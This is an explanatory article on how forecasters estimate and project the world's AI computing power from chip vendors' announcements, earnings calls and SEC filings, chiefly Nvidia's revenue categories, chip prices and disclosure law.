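# Estimating and forecasting AI computing power from chip vendors' announcements and SEC filings

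## What is being estimated, and why vendors are the main source

Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity of hardware to do arithmetic. AI companies get theirs from AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are data-centre processors built for the enormous volumes of simple arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Forecasters of AI want to know the total computing power of the world's AI chips and how fast it is growing. No public register records either number, so forecasters estimate both, mostly from what chip companies tell investors and customers and from the accounts they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator.

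### Why the total matters

Developers have improved AI largely by using more computation. OpenAI trained its early language model GPT-2 with about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations and the later GPT-4 with about 2.1 × 10²⁵, almost 10,000 times as many, according to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI is a research organisation whose estimates of the world's chip stock are the usual starting point for other writers on the subject.

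A company can outgrow the world's chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together probably had 15 to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow little faster than the total supply. So anyone who projects the training trend into the 2030s is also implicitly making a claim about total chip output.

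The US government restricts which AI chips companies may sell to China, so it also has reason to want an estimate of China's computing power. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, argued that without a credible estimate, any judgement of whether the restrictions work relies on hunches.

### Chips and units

A chip's speed is the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second, written FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). The rating is hard to interpret without the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. AI chips commonly work with 16, 8 or 4 bits, and halving the bits roughly doubles the rated speed but reduces precision.

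The word "chip" can mean either a die, which is one piece of silicon, or a package, which is the finished component and may hold several dies plus memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its main product line since 2025, have two processor dies in each package, so counting dies gives twice the number that counting packages does.

To add up chips of different strengths, forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated speed. The H100 came out in 2022 and was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates it at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100e. By contrast, Nvidia's H20 is a chip weakened to comply with US export rules for China. Nvidia sold an estimated 325,000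 H20s in the last quarter of 2024, which the Epoch AI data counts as fewer than 49,000 H100e.

### From designer to developer

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it, starting with a designer. Nvidia and AMD design chips and sell them under their own names. Broadcom helps customers turn their own designs into custom accelerators. Its biggest such customer is Google, which designs the overall architecture of the TPU and leaves the physical design and the manufacturing orders to Broadcom.

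Chip designers place their orders with TSMC in Taiwan, which fabricates nearly all of the world's AI chips. Three memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply most of the high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which sits beside the processor dies and costs more than any other component, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC joins the dies and memory into a package. Server builders such as Dell and Supermicro mount the packages in servers, though Nvidia sells some complete servers itself. Cloud and internet companies then buy the servers and install them in data centres. Five of these companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. AI developers are last in the chain. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, while Google designs chips, runs a cloud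 and develops models.

Most of these companies are publicly traded and publish accounts every quarter. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, is not publicly traded. OpenAI wasn't either in November 2026, when Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reported that Anthropic was days from going public and that OpenAI would probably follow in the new year.

Forecasters rely mainly on chip designers' accounts because designers' revenue is tied most closely to AI chips. TSMC's revenue also includes phone processors. Cloud companies' capital spending covers buildings and electrical equipment as well as chips, so outsiders can't work out a chip count from the $230 billion that the same five companies spent in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia, by contrast, reports "compute" revenue every quarter, and almost all of it comes from AI chips and the servers around them. Nvidia's chips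 made up over 66% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, so this one figure covers most of what forecasters want to measure, though the remaining third is much harder to estimate.

### Why nobody simply counts the chips

Vendors know exactly how many chips they ship but mostly do not disclose the number. Nvidia has disclosed the most, occasionally publishing totals for whole generations of chips.

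AI computing power can also be estimated by adding up individual data centers, but so far this count is incomplete. In September 2026, the survey behind Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. Customs records, which Epoch AI collects in a separate database, help show which countries the chips end up in.

AI developers could answer part of the question by disclosing their own capacity, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI is the only leading developer to have done so over time. OpenAI reported its capacity as electrical power, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting the 2025 figure into chips requires assumptions about which chips OpenAI rents, and gives an estimate of about 1.7 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19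 million.

One can also ignore hardware and estimate how much computing power the known work would need. ChinaTalk did this for China alongside a tally of chips bought, smuggled, made at home and rented abroad. Two writers worked separately, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The match is only slightly reassuring, because the demand estimate depends heavily on an uncertain assumption. Its author calculates that China needs at least 558,000 H100e for its training and everyday use of AI, then divides by the share of installed chips running at a given moment, which he assumes is 20%. His plausible range for that share, 10 to 30%, gives anything from 1.9 to 5.6 million H100e.

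### Produced, sold, installed, used

People who ask how many AI chips exist may mean any of four quantities. A chip is produced when the finished package leaves the factory, sold when the designer books the revenue, installed when it is running in a data centre, and used when someone is running work on it.

Chip production can exceed sales. In April 2025, new US export rules blocked AMD from exporting the MI308, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market, and the company took an $800 million charge.

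The gap between chips sold and chips installed is bigger and affects every total. Nvidia may book a sale when a server builder takes the chips, some time before any cloud company has the finished machine. Installation then takes from a few weeks to about three months, based on what the cloud company CoreWeave told investors in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to come online, or 12 million if they take two.

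"Used" can mean two things. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI covers all the computing power available to the company, whether busy or idle. ChinaTalk's 20% is the share working at a given moment, which is a much smaller quantity.

Epoch AI's headline total is meant to count chips that vendors have delivered and that are ready to install, but the evidence does not always allow this. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman, 2025) explains that the figures for Google reflect chips that Broadcom has manufactured, while those for Amazon start from the size of known data centres. The world total therefore combines figures that measure slightly different things.

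### The chain of inference

The basic calculation is short:

revenue ÷ average selling price = number of chips

number of chips × rated speed of each = computing power

For example, Epoch AI's data for the third quarter of 2025 correspond to about $23.3 billion of sales of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, at an average of $43,000 each. Dividing sales by price gives 541,000 chips. Each has about 2.53 times the rated speed of an H100, so together they amount to 1.37 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.16 to 1.61 million.

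Both the revenue and the price are estimates. Nvidia does not publish B300 revenue, so Epoch AI divides the company's compute revenue among chip models, and it estimates the price from press and analyst reports. Errors in either figure carry over into the final estimate. If Nvidia's true average price was 10% higher than assumed, the estimates of ch
ips and computing power are both 10% too high.

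Vendors' figures give an estimate of computing power sold. To estimate computing power in use, a forecaster has to adjust for installation delays, retired chips, and idle time. Retirements matter least when sales are growing quickly. If sales grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, chips more than two years old make up 1/2.5², or 16%, of all the computing power ever sold, and chips more than three years old make up about 6%. Epoch AI leaves out retirements for this reason, though the omission would matter more if growth slowed.

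In the last step, projection, the forecaster extends the past series forward or builds on what vendors say about future sales. Revenue growth alone is a poor guide because chips keep delivering more performance per dollar. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more rated performance each year, after inflation, so computing power has grown much faster than spending.

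### How much there is, and how fast it grows

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e. Even without cooling or other equipment, the chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. The total covers five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of the underlying estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI trusts its Nvidia figures most and its Amazon figures least.

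By May the estimate for the end of 2025 was 20 million H100-equivalents. Much of the increase comes from the later end date, since the January data for both Nvidia and Google's TPUs stopped in late October or early November. Epoch AI's count of physical chips shipped by late 2025 is also about 20 million, because strong and weak chips happen to average about one H100 each.

Along with the January total, Epoch AI published a growth rate of 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months, based on an exponential trend fitted to the computing power sold each quarter since 2022. An older Epoch AI estimate, which covered only Nvidia chips and went back to 2019, was 2.3 times a year.

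Epoch AI has since replaced the 3.3 figure. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (29 October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, when ChatGPT's success caused a surge in demand for the new H100. The earlier trend line averaged that surge with the slower years that followed. The choice of rate matters for forecasting because, over three years, 3.3 compounds to a factor of 36 and 2.5 to a factor of 16.

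Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

These rates describe new sales. The accumulated stock grew by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT that draws on Epoch AI's data. Roughly 12 million H100e had been sold by mid-2025, so this growth implies about 31 million by mid-2026.

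These figures all use chips' rated speed. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, instead compared chips by how many requests they could serve at once when running AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. By that measure, the same stock of hardware grew 4.6 times over the year.

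## What vendors must disclose, what they choose to disclose, and what the law attaches to each

No US law or accounting standard requires a chip company to report how many chips it sold, or how much it earned from each model. Companies must report revenue, but they have a lot of freedom in how they break it down. Most of the other numbers forecasters use, such as chip shipments and product-line sales, are voluntary disclosures, and companies tend to publish them in places where an error carries far less legal risk than it would in an annual report.

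### From the annual report to the product page

Form 10-K, the annual report, carries the most legal weight. It contains a description of the business, management's discussion of the results, and financial statements with detailed notes. An outside auditor checks the statements and notes but not the rest, and both parts contain facts that bear on chip counts. Nvidia reports its revenue by category and its commitments to suppliers in the notes, and discusses which generation of chips sold best in management's discussion.

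The chief executive and the finance chief must each certify the report. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an executive who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it is non-compliant can go to prison for up to 20 years. Investors who traded in reliance on a false statement in a filed document can sue under Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, and the defendant must then prove good faith. A company that sells new shares or bonds to the public usually makes its latest 10-K and 10-Qs part of the offering documents. Buyers can then use Section 11 of the Securities Act, which is harsher than Section 18, to recover losses from a material error without showing that the company meant to deceive anyone.

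Form 10-Q, the quarterly report, has the same certifications, but the auditor only reviews it, asking questions and looking for anomalies rather than testing the records. Nvidia (2026) filed its 10-Q for the quarter ending 26 July 2026 on the day it announced its results. Besides revenue, the filing reports inventories, which help estimate the gap between chips produced and chips sold. Nvidia held $6.9 billion of finished goods, valued at cost, at the end of the quarter. Its cost of revenue for the quarter was $24.1 billion, so this stock equalled about 26 days of sales.

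Companies use Form 8-K to report particular events, generally within four business days. In April 2025, Nvidia used one to disclose that the US government now required a licence to export the H20 chip to China, and that the company expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. The eventual charge was $4.5 billion. Filings rarely put a dollar figure on a single chip model, though this figure measures unsold stock and purchase obligations rather than sales.

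Companies also submit the earnings release and the finance chief's written commentary to the SEC, attached to an 8-K. They usually "furnish" these documents instead of "filing" them, which gives them a lower legal status. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025) for the October 2025 quarter states that the release and commentary are not subject to liability under Section 18, Section 11 or Section 12(a)(2), a related provision on false statements in the sale of new securities.

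Furnished documents remain subject to Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud. It covers false or misleading statements to investors in any medium, but a plaintiff has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. An honest mistake in a release is therefore unlikely to cost a company much in court. The main figures in the release do have to match the 10-Q, which gives the company some incentive to get them right.

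Rule 10b-5 covers earnings calls too. Companies often give figures on calls that they haven't put in writing anywhere else, but speakers and transcribers make mistakes. On Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, finance chief Colette Kress gave the new quarterly dividend as $0.20 a share, and co-founder Jensen Huang corrected it to $0.25. The published transcript of Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, quotes Kress as saying that a site in Ohio could represent "approximately $1.5 million NVIDIA GPUs", when she presumably meant 1.5 million GPUs. Unit counts taken from transcripts are therefore worth checking against another source.

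Vendors often give unit counts and product plans in keynote speeches. Rule 10b-5 can apply to these speeches too, but courts tend to treat vague enthusiasm as sales talk that no reasonable investor relies on. Huang's comment in the November 2025 release that Blackwell sales were "off the charts" would probably fall into this category, but a specific count of chips already shipped would not. Some large numbers are specific but mean less than they seem to. Kress told investors in May that a Google cloud system could support up to 960,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which would be true even if Google never bought that many.

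Product pages give rated speed, memory and power consumption. A false specification exposes the vendor mainly to claims under advertising law and customer contracts. Securities law matters only if the error is important enough to mislead investors. Nvidia reserves the right to change specifications without notice. The rated speeds used to calculate H100-equivalents therefore come from the type of disclosure with the weakest backing in securities law, although customers can test the chips themselves.

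### What the disclosure rules require

US accounting standards require companies to report results by segment. They define a segment largely by what the top decision-maker, usually the chief executive, reviews when running the business. According to Nvidia, its chief executive reviews revenue and operating income for two segments, Compute & Networking and Graphics. If the chief executive instead reviewed profits for each chip model, Nvidia might have to publish results by model.

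A company must also report revenue for each product or group of similar products. It judges which products are similar, and a group can be very broad. Nvidia's Data Center category, for example, contains several generations of AI chips along with other processors, networking equipment and software.

When a single customer provides 10% or more of revenue, companies must also disclose the amount and the segment, but not the customer's name. In the July 2026 quarter, one direct customer provided 16% of Nvidia's revenue, or about $15.4 billion. Over the half-year, three direct customers provided 16%, 15% and 13%. Direct customers include server makers, so they may not be the companies that will run the chips.

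**Management's discussion.** Item 303 of Regulation S-K, which governs management's discussion of results, comes closest to requiring companies to disclose unit sales. When revenue changes materially, the company must describe how much of the change came from prices, volumes or new products. A full numerical breakdown would give forecasters much of what they want. For example, if revenue doubled and the company attributed a fifth of the increase to higher prices, they could estimate how much more it had shipped.

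Actual explanations can be much less detailed. Nvidia's Compute & Networking revenue rose from $41.3 billion in the July 2025 quarter to $88.3 billion a year later. Nvidia attributed the increase, in a single sentence, to the ramp-up of Blackwell Ultra, the product line that includes the B300, and did not separate price from volume.

Item 303 is more useful where it requires companies to discuss known trends and uncertainties. In the same 10-Q, Nvidia stated that Blackwell still made up most of its system shipments and that production shipments of Rubin had begun after the quarter ended. It also disclosed that shipments to China of its older Hopper data-centre chips, which include the H100 and H200, were less than 1% of Data Center revenue. That puts them below $890 million, an upper limit for anyone estimating China's legal imports.

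**Commitments and unfulfilled contracts.** Until a reform took effect in 2021, the SEC required companies to include a table of contractual obligations, including purchase obligations, in the 10-K. Companies must now discuss their material cash needs, but they can choose the form. Accounting standards separately require them to disclose certain long-term purchase commitments. Nvidia still publishes a year-by-year table, with $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments at the end of July 2026, but it does not break down the total by chip model.

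Companies must report revenue that they have contracted for but not yet earned. They may leave out contracts originally expected to last one year or less, so the reported total can omit a great many hardware orders. Nvidia reported only $3.2 billion from longer contracts at the end of July, and it had already billed customers for all but $244 million of that. In May, Kress had expressed "full confidence" in $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin revenue from 2025 through 2027. The two numbers are compatible because the larger one includes revenue already earned, as well as orders and expected demand that fall outside the rule.

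A newer accounting standard will require companies to disclose the inventory purchases included in each expense line. Nvidia will adopt it in its annual report for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. This may help forecasters, who could compare those purchases with estimates of what each chip costs to make, though they would still have to guess the mix of chip models.

**Selective disclosure.** Under Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), a company that gives important non-public information to analysts or investors must also give it to the public, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional or promptly afterwards if it was accidental. The rule does not otherwise require companies to disclose anything. The SEC enforces the rule, and a breach does not by itself give shareholders grounds to sue for fraud.

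Companies can satisfy Regulation FD through social media if they have told investors where to look. Nvidia's list includes its blogs, its YouTube channel and Huang's personal account on X. Forecasters should therefore receive Nvidia's statements about volumes as soon as Wall Street does. But the rule does not generally cover ordinary business conversations with suppliers and customers, so TSMC and the server makers can know much more about quantities than investors do.

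The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements such as forecasts. It protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings. Even without adequate warnings, the plaintiff has to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

Nvidia's head of investor relations opens its calls by warning that results may differ materially and referring listeners to the company's filings, because a spoken forecast needs such a notice to qualify for the safe harbour protection that warnings provide. The safe harbour does not cover statements of past fact or audited accounts, and it does not stop the SEC from bringing a case.

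The legal protection for a unit count therefore depends on whether it describes the past or the future. On the August call, Kress announced that Amazon's cloud business was deploying 2 million additional GPUs between that quarter and the one ending in July 2028. Because this statement is mostly about the future, investors would have a hard time winning a lawsuit over it if Amazon took only half as many. A claim that Nvidia had already delivered 2 million GPUs would not have that protection.

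Chinese regulators require more detail. Their standards for annual reports make companies that mainly sell physical goods disclose the quantities they produced, sold and held in stock, so Cambricon, an AI chip designer listed in Shanghai, reports how many units it made and sold. Forecasters can start from that count, but they have to estimate Nvidia's.

### Nvidia's change of categories in 2026

Until 2026, Nvidia split its Data Center revenue into compute and networking, which let forecasters exclude networking equipment before estimating the number of chips. The split also had strong legal backing, since it appeared in the audited notes of the 10-K for the fiscal year ending in January 2025, with $102.2 billion for compute and $13.0 billion for networking.

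In its release of 20 May 2026, Nvidia (2026) replaced these categories with two customer groups. "Hyperscale" covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. "ACIE" (AI clouds, industrial and enterprise) covers specialist companies that rent out AI chips, as well as businesses and governments that build their own data centres. For that one quarter, which ended in April, Nvidia also gave the old figures, which Kress introduced on the call with the words "For your models". They were $60.4 billion for compute and $14.8 billion for networking.

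When an analyst asked what had driven the change, Huang replied that Nvidia wanted investors to understand the business better and that the new groups were the simplest way to divide it. He said that the customers in each group use different systems and that Nvidia sells to them in different ways, with only five or six hyperscalers in one group and a very large number of smaller buyers in the other.

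That's a reasonable explanation, but the new categories also suit Nvidia's pitch to investors. In his next answer, Huang used them to argue that Nvidia should grow faster than the hyperscalers' capital spending, since about half of its Data Center revenue came from other customers, many of whom have no interest in designing their own chips. The two groups are less independent than this suggests, as Nvidia's July 10-Q listed hyperscalers' use of AI clouds among the reasons for ACIE's growth.

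Nvidia has already moved the boundary between the groups. In May, it reported Hyperscale revenue of $38 billion for the April quarter. Three months later, it published a ten-quarter table in which the same figure was $43.1 billion, because it had moved one unnamed company from ACIE to Hyperscale after that company's business model changed. The latest table is therefore a better source for the whole series than a combination of old releases.

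The compute and networking figures did not survive in dollars in the next quarter's main documents. In its August release, Nvidia (2026) gave neither figure, and the 10-Q's notes and management's discussion contain only the customer groups. In her prepared remarks on the August call, however, Kress mentioned that networking revenue had grown 18% from the previous quarter. This is enough to reconstruct the split:

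networking: $14.8 billion × 1.18 = about $17.5 billion

compute: $89.0 billion − $17.5 billion = about $71.5 billion

Rounding in the published numbers adds only about $0.1 to $0.2 billion of error. The calculation assumes that Kress's "Networking business" matches the old category, and its legal backing is now a remark on a call instead of an audited note.

For the quarter ending in October 2026, Nvidia reported Data Center revenue of $107.6 billion. Kress also volunteered that the Rubin platform had brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Revenue by generation is valuable to forecasters, but in August Kress had described the platform as including central processors and networking as well as GPUs, so dividing the whole $20 billion by the price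 of a Rubin GPU would overestimate the number of GPUs sold.

If networking kept the 19.6% share of Data Center revenue implied for July, October's compute revenue would be about $86.5 billion. Holding the share constant is risky over longer periods. Nvidia's reported growth rates imply that networking rose from about 13% of Data Center revenue in the April 2025 quarter to 20% a year later. A forecaster who applied the 13% share to the April 2026 quarter would have overestimated both compute revenue and the number of chips by about 9%.

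It is also easy to confuse compute revenue with Nvidia's Compute & Networking segment, which still appears in every 10-Q. The segment includes networking equipment, as its name suggests, along with products for cars. It does not match Data Center revenue either, as these figures from Nvidia and Tom's Hardware show:

| Quarter ending | Data Center revenue | Hyperscale | ACIE | Compute & Networking segment |
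|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July 2025 | $41.1bn | $24.2bn | $16.9bn | $41.3bn |
| April 2026 | $75.2bn | $43.1bn | $32.2bn | $74.6bn |
| July 2026 | $89.0bn | $48.7bn | $40.3bn | $88.3bn |
| October 2026 | $107.6bn | $60.1bn | $47.5bn | $106bn |

The segment was slightly larger than Data Center revenue in the July 2025 quarter and slightly smaller in the July 2026 quarter. Since the segment includes automotive products that Data Center revenue excludes, at least $0.7 billion of Data Center revenue must have been in the Graphics segment in the July 2026 quarter. Using the segment to estimate compute revenue that quarter would have given a figure more than 20% too high.

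### The cryptocurrency-mining case

Nvidia has faced legal action over cryptocurrency-related demand that was hidden in its gaming revenue. In 2017, people mining Ethereum and other cryptocurrencies bought large numbers of its gaming graphics cards. Nvidia reported sales of its mining-specific processors outside its gaming business, but it counted miners' purchases of gaming cards as gaming revenue, so investors could not easily tell how much of the growth depended on cryptocurrency prices.

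In May 2022, the SEC announced a settlement with Nvidia over its 10-Qs for the quarters ending in July and October 2017. The SEC found that Nvidia had information showing that cryptocurrency mining was a significant reason for the growth in gaming sales, but didn't disclose it. Nvidia had discussed the effect of cryptocurrency on other parts of its business, which made the omission more misleading. The company paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. This was less than 0.1% of its $9.7 billion revenue for the fiscal year that included those quarters.

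Shareholders had brought their own case in December 2018, after mining demand collapsed and Nvidia's share price fell sharply. They alleged under Rule 10b-5 that Nvidia and its executives had misled investors about how much revenue came from miners. The appeal became known as *E. Ohman J:or Fonder v. Nvidia*, after a Swedish investment firm among the plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs did not have Nvidia's sales records, so they hired an economic consultancy, Prysm Group, to reconstruct them. Prysm used public data on the computing power of cryptocurrency networks to estimate how many graphics processors the miners needed. It then multiplied that number by Nvidia's estimated market share and by price. This is essentially the AI chip calculation in reverse, since it goes from computing power to chips to revenue. Prysm concluded that Nvidia had understated its mining revenue by about $1.1 billion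 over 15 months. The investment bank RBC Capital Markets had separately estimated the understatement at about $1.35 billion.

Nvidia objected that an outside expert's assumptions could not replace evidence of what its executives had known. A district court dismissed the case in 2021, but in August 2023 a divided appeals court revived part of it, relying on both the estimates and former employees' accounts of internal sales data. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Nvidia's appeal but dismissed it in December 2024 without deciding the question.

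The case returned to the district court, which on 25 March 2026 certified a class of investors who had bought Nvidia shares between August 2017 and November 2018. In its August 2026 filing, nearly eight years after the suit began, Nvidia reported that it had set aside no money for the case because it considered a loss reasonably possible but not probable. The courts have let the suit proceed on the basis of the reconstruction, but have not decided whether its numbers are right.

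Both cases concern statements that allegedly misled investors by leaving something out. Neither established a general duty to publish unit sales or identify final buyers. A company that does not disclose how many chips it sold runs little legal risk, as long as the omission does not make its other statements misleading.

### Quarterly or half-yearly reports

Forecasters could also get these disclosures less often. In September 2025, President Donald Trump called for companies to report every six months instead of every quarter. SEC chairman Paul Atkins responded that the agency would propose a rule change, and argued that the market should determine how often companies report. Nvidia was still publishing quarterly results in November 2026.

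Companies could still report quarterly if the minimum requirement changed, and investors might well insist on it. But if a vendor published results only every half-year, forecasters would have half as many data points with which to date a change in growth or the arrival of a new chip. Epoch AI estimates that computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, which is about 26% from one quarter to the next and 58% from one half-year to the next. Half-yearly totals would also make it harder to see how quickly a new generation of chips took over. Rubin's first two quarters of sales, for example, both fall in the half-year that ends in January 2027, so they would be combined in one total.

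## From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia's chips provide about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, so how its revenue is converted into a number of chips affects the estimate of the world total more than any other step. Epoch AI publishes its model of that conversion and the evidence for each input. The model starts from Nvidia's compute revenue, removes the part that isn't hardware, splits the rest among chip types, and divides the revenue from each type by an estimated price per chip.

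### Splitting the revenue

The series begins in 2022 because AI chips probably last three to six years and sales have grown so quickly that chips sold earlier add little to the total. Compute revenue was about $11 billion in fiscal 2023 (roughly February 2022 to January 2023), $39 billion in fiscal 2024, $102 billion in fiscal 2025 and $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI estimated the fiscal 2023 figure by assuming that compute was 75% of Data Center revenue, because Nvidia did not report compute and networking separately for that period.

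Compute revenue includes GPUs, central processors (CPUs) and some of the links between them, as well as AI software and a cloud service, DGX Cloud. Software and cloud brought in about $2 billion in 2024, out of roughly $100 billion in compute revenue, so the model uses a hardware share of 95 to 99%. Nvidia reportedly runs DGX Cloud mostly on capacity rented from Oracle and other cloud companies, so the service doesn't add a large number of uncounted chips.

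Splitting the rest by chip is harder, and Epoch AI relies mostly on remarks in Nvidia's earnings commentary. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025. For the April quarter, it said that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of Data Center compute revenue and disclosed $4.6 billion of H20 sales. By the October 2025 quarter, the B300 made up two-thirds of Blackwell revenue.

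Where Nvidia gave no sales figure for a product, its revenue by country sometimes helps. China provided 19% of Data Center revenue while Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800 there, versions of the A100 and H100 modified to meet the export rules. The model therefore assigns those two chips about 20% of revenue for that period. Other cases need more guesswork. For example, Nvidia put B300 sales through July 2025 in the "tens of billions" of dollars, which Epoch AI interprets as perhaps half of all Blackwell sales.

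The model also counts the H200, an H100 with more memory, as an H100, and the B100, a weaker Blackwell chip, as a B200.

### What each chip costs

Nvidia doesn't publish prices for its main AI chips, and large buyers negotiate their own. The ranges below, from Epoch AI, are for Nvidia's compute revenue per chip, which can differ from the price of a chip bought alone. The middle value is the geometric mean (the square root of low × high).

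| Chip | Year | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 |
| B200 | 2024–25 | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 |
| B300 | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 |

**H100.** The most direct evidence of price is Jensen Huang's disclosure in October 2025 that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion. That averages $25,000 each, although both totals look rounded.

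Outside estimates vary more. In March 2024, CNBC reported that analysts generally put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, without distinguishing chips from servers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimated in May 2023 that the eight GPUs in an Nvidia server cost $195,000, or about $24,000 each. Epoch AI found no other report of a price that low that year, when H100s were scarce, and it is unclear whether anyone could get it without buying the whole server. By September 2024, SemiAnalysis quoted $20,000 to $23,000 after price cuts. A year later, it estimated the price of an entire eight-GPU server for hyperscalers at $190,000, which is less than $24,000 per GPU, including the server's other components. Over the same period, public list prices for servers stayed at around $35,000 per GPU, so they are a poor guide to what the biggest customers pay.

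The model's ranges for 2024 and 2025 are higher than the figures in most of these later reports. One reason is the H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory compared with the H100's 80. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, the extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,000. If Nvidia keeps 75% of the selling price as gross profit, the price is four times the cost, so the H200 would sell for about $4,000 more. At least one analyst expected the H200 to make up most Hopper sales from the second half of 2024.

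Sources agree most closely on the H20. Reuters reported a price of $12,000 to $15,000 per card in February 2024, and the hardware site TechPowerUp reported $12,000 that July. Reuters later cited analysts who estimated that Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion. The revenue split gives a similar total, since the H20's share of about 13% of fiscal 2025 compute revenue is $13.3 billion, or 1.09 million chips at $12,200 each.

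**B200.** In March 2024, Huang held up a Blackwell chip and said it would cost "30, 40 thousand dollars". Epoch AI separately estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a price of roughly $25,000 to $32,000 at a gross margin of 75 to 80%. It gives this calculation less weight because nobody outside Nvidia knows the B200's margin.

Most Blackwell chips are sold inside a rack called the NVL72, which combines 72 GPUs with 36 of Nvidia's Grace CPUs. SemiAnalysis put the price of a B200 version of the rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million depending on the buyer, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. The model uses $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, since part of the rack's price covers networking.

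**B300.** HSBC estimated $3 million for the B300 version of the rack, about 15% more than for its predecessor. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per rack, or $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU, but it buys fewer AI chips than hyperscalers do. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200, which would add $6,000 to the price at $15 per gigabyte and the same fourfold markup. Epoch AI adds 10 to 20% to its B200 price range, which gives $38,000 to $49,000 for the B300.

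All the evidence on Blackwell prices dates from 2024 and 2025, and memory has since become much more expensive. Those prices probably still hold for most of 2026 because, according to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has been absorbing the higher costs on orders it had already accepted. New prices will apply from fiscal 2028, which begins around February 2027, but Nvidia hasn't disclosed how much they will rise or for which products. A forecaster who keeps using $43,000 after that will count some of the price increase as additional chips.

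### What else the revenue pays for

Some of Nvidia's compute revenue comes from things other than AI chips, and including that revenue makes the chip count too high unless the price range accounts for it.

When Nvidia sells an assembled server, it also earns money on the circuit boards, CPUs and other parts. One breakdown of an eight-GPU H100 server priced the whole machine 38% above its GPUs, so the other components made up 38/138, or about 28%, of the server's price. Their effect on Nvidia's total revenue is limited because Dell, Supermicro and others assemble most servers. An industry article from 2023 estimated that Nvidia's own servers provided 20% of its Data Center revenue. On those figures, the other components made up less than 6% of Data Center revenue (28% of 20%), and some of that would count as networking.

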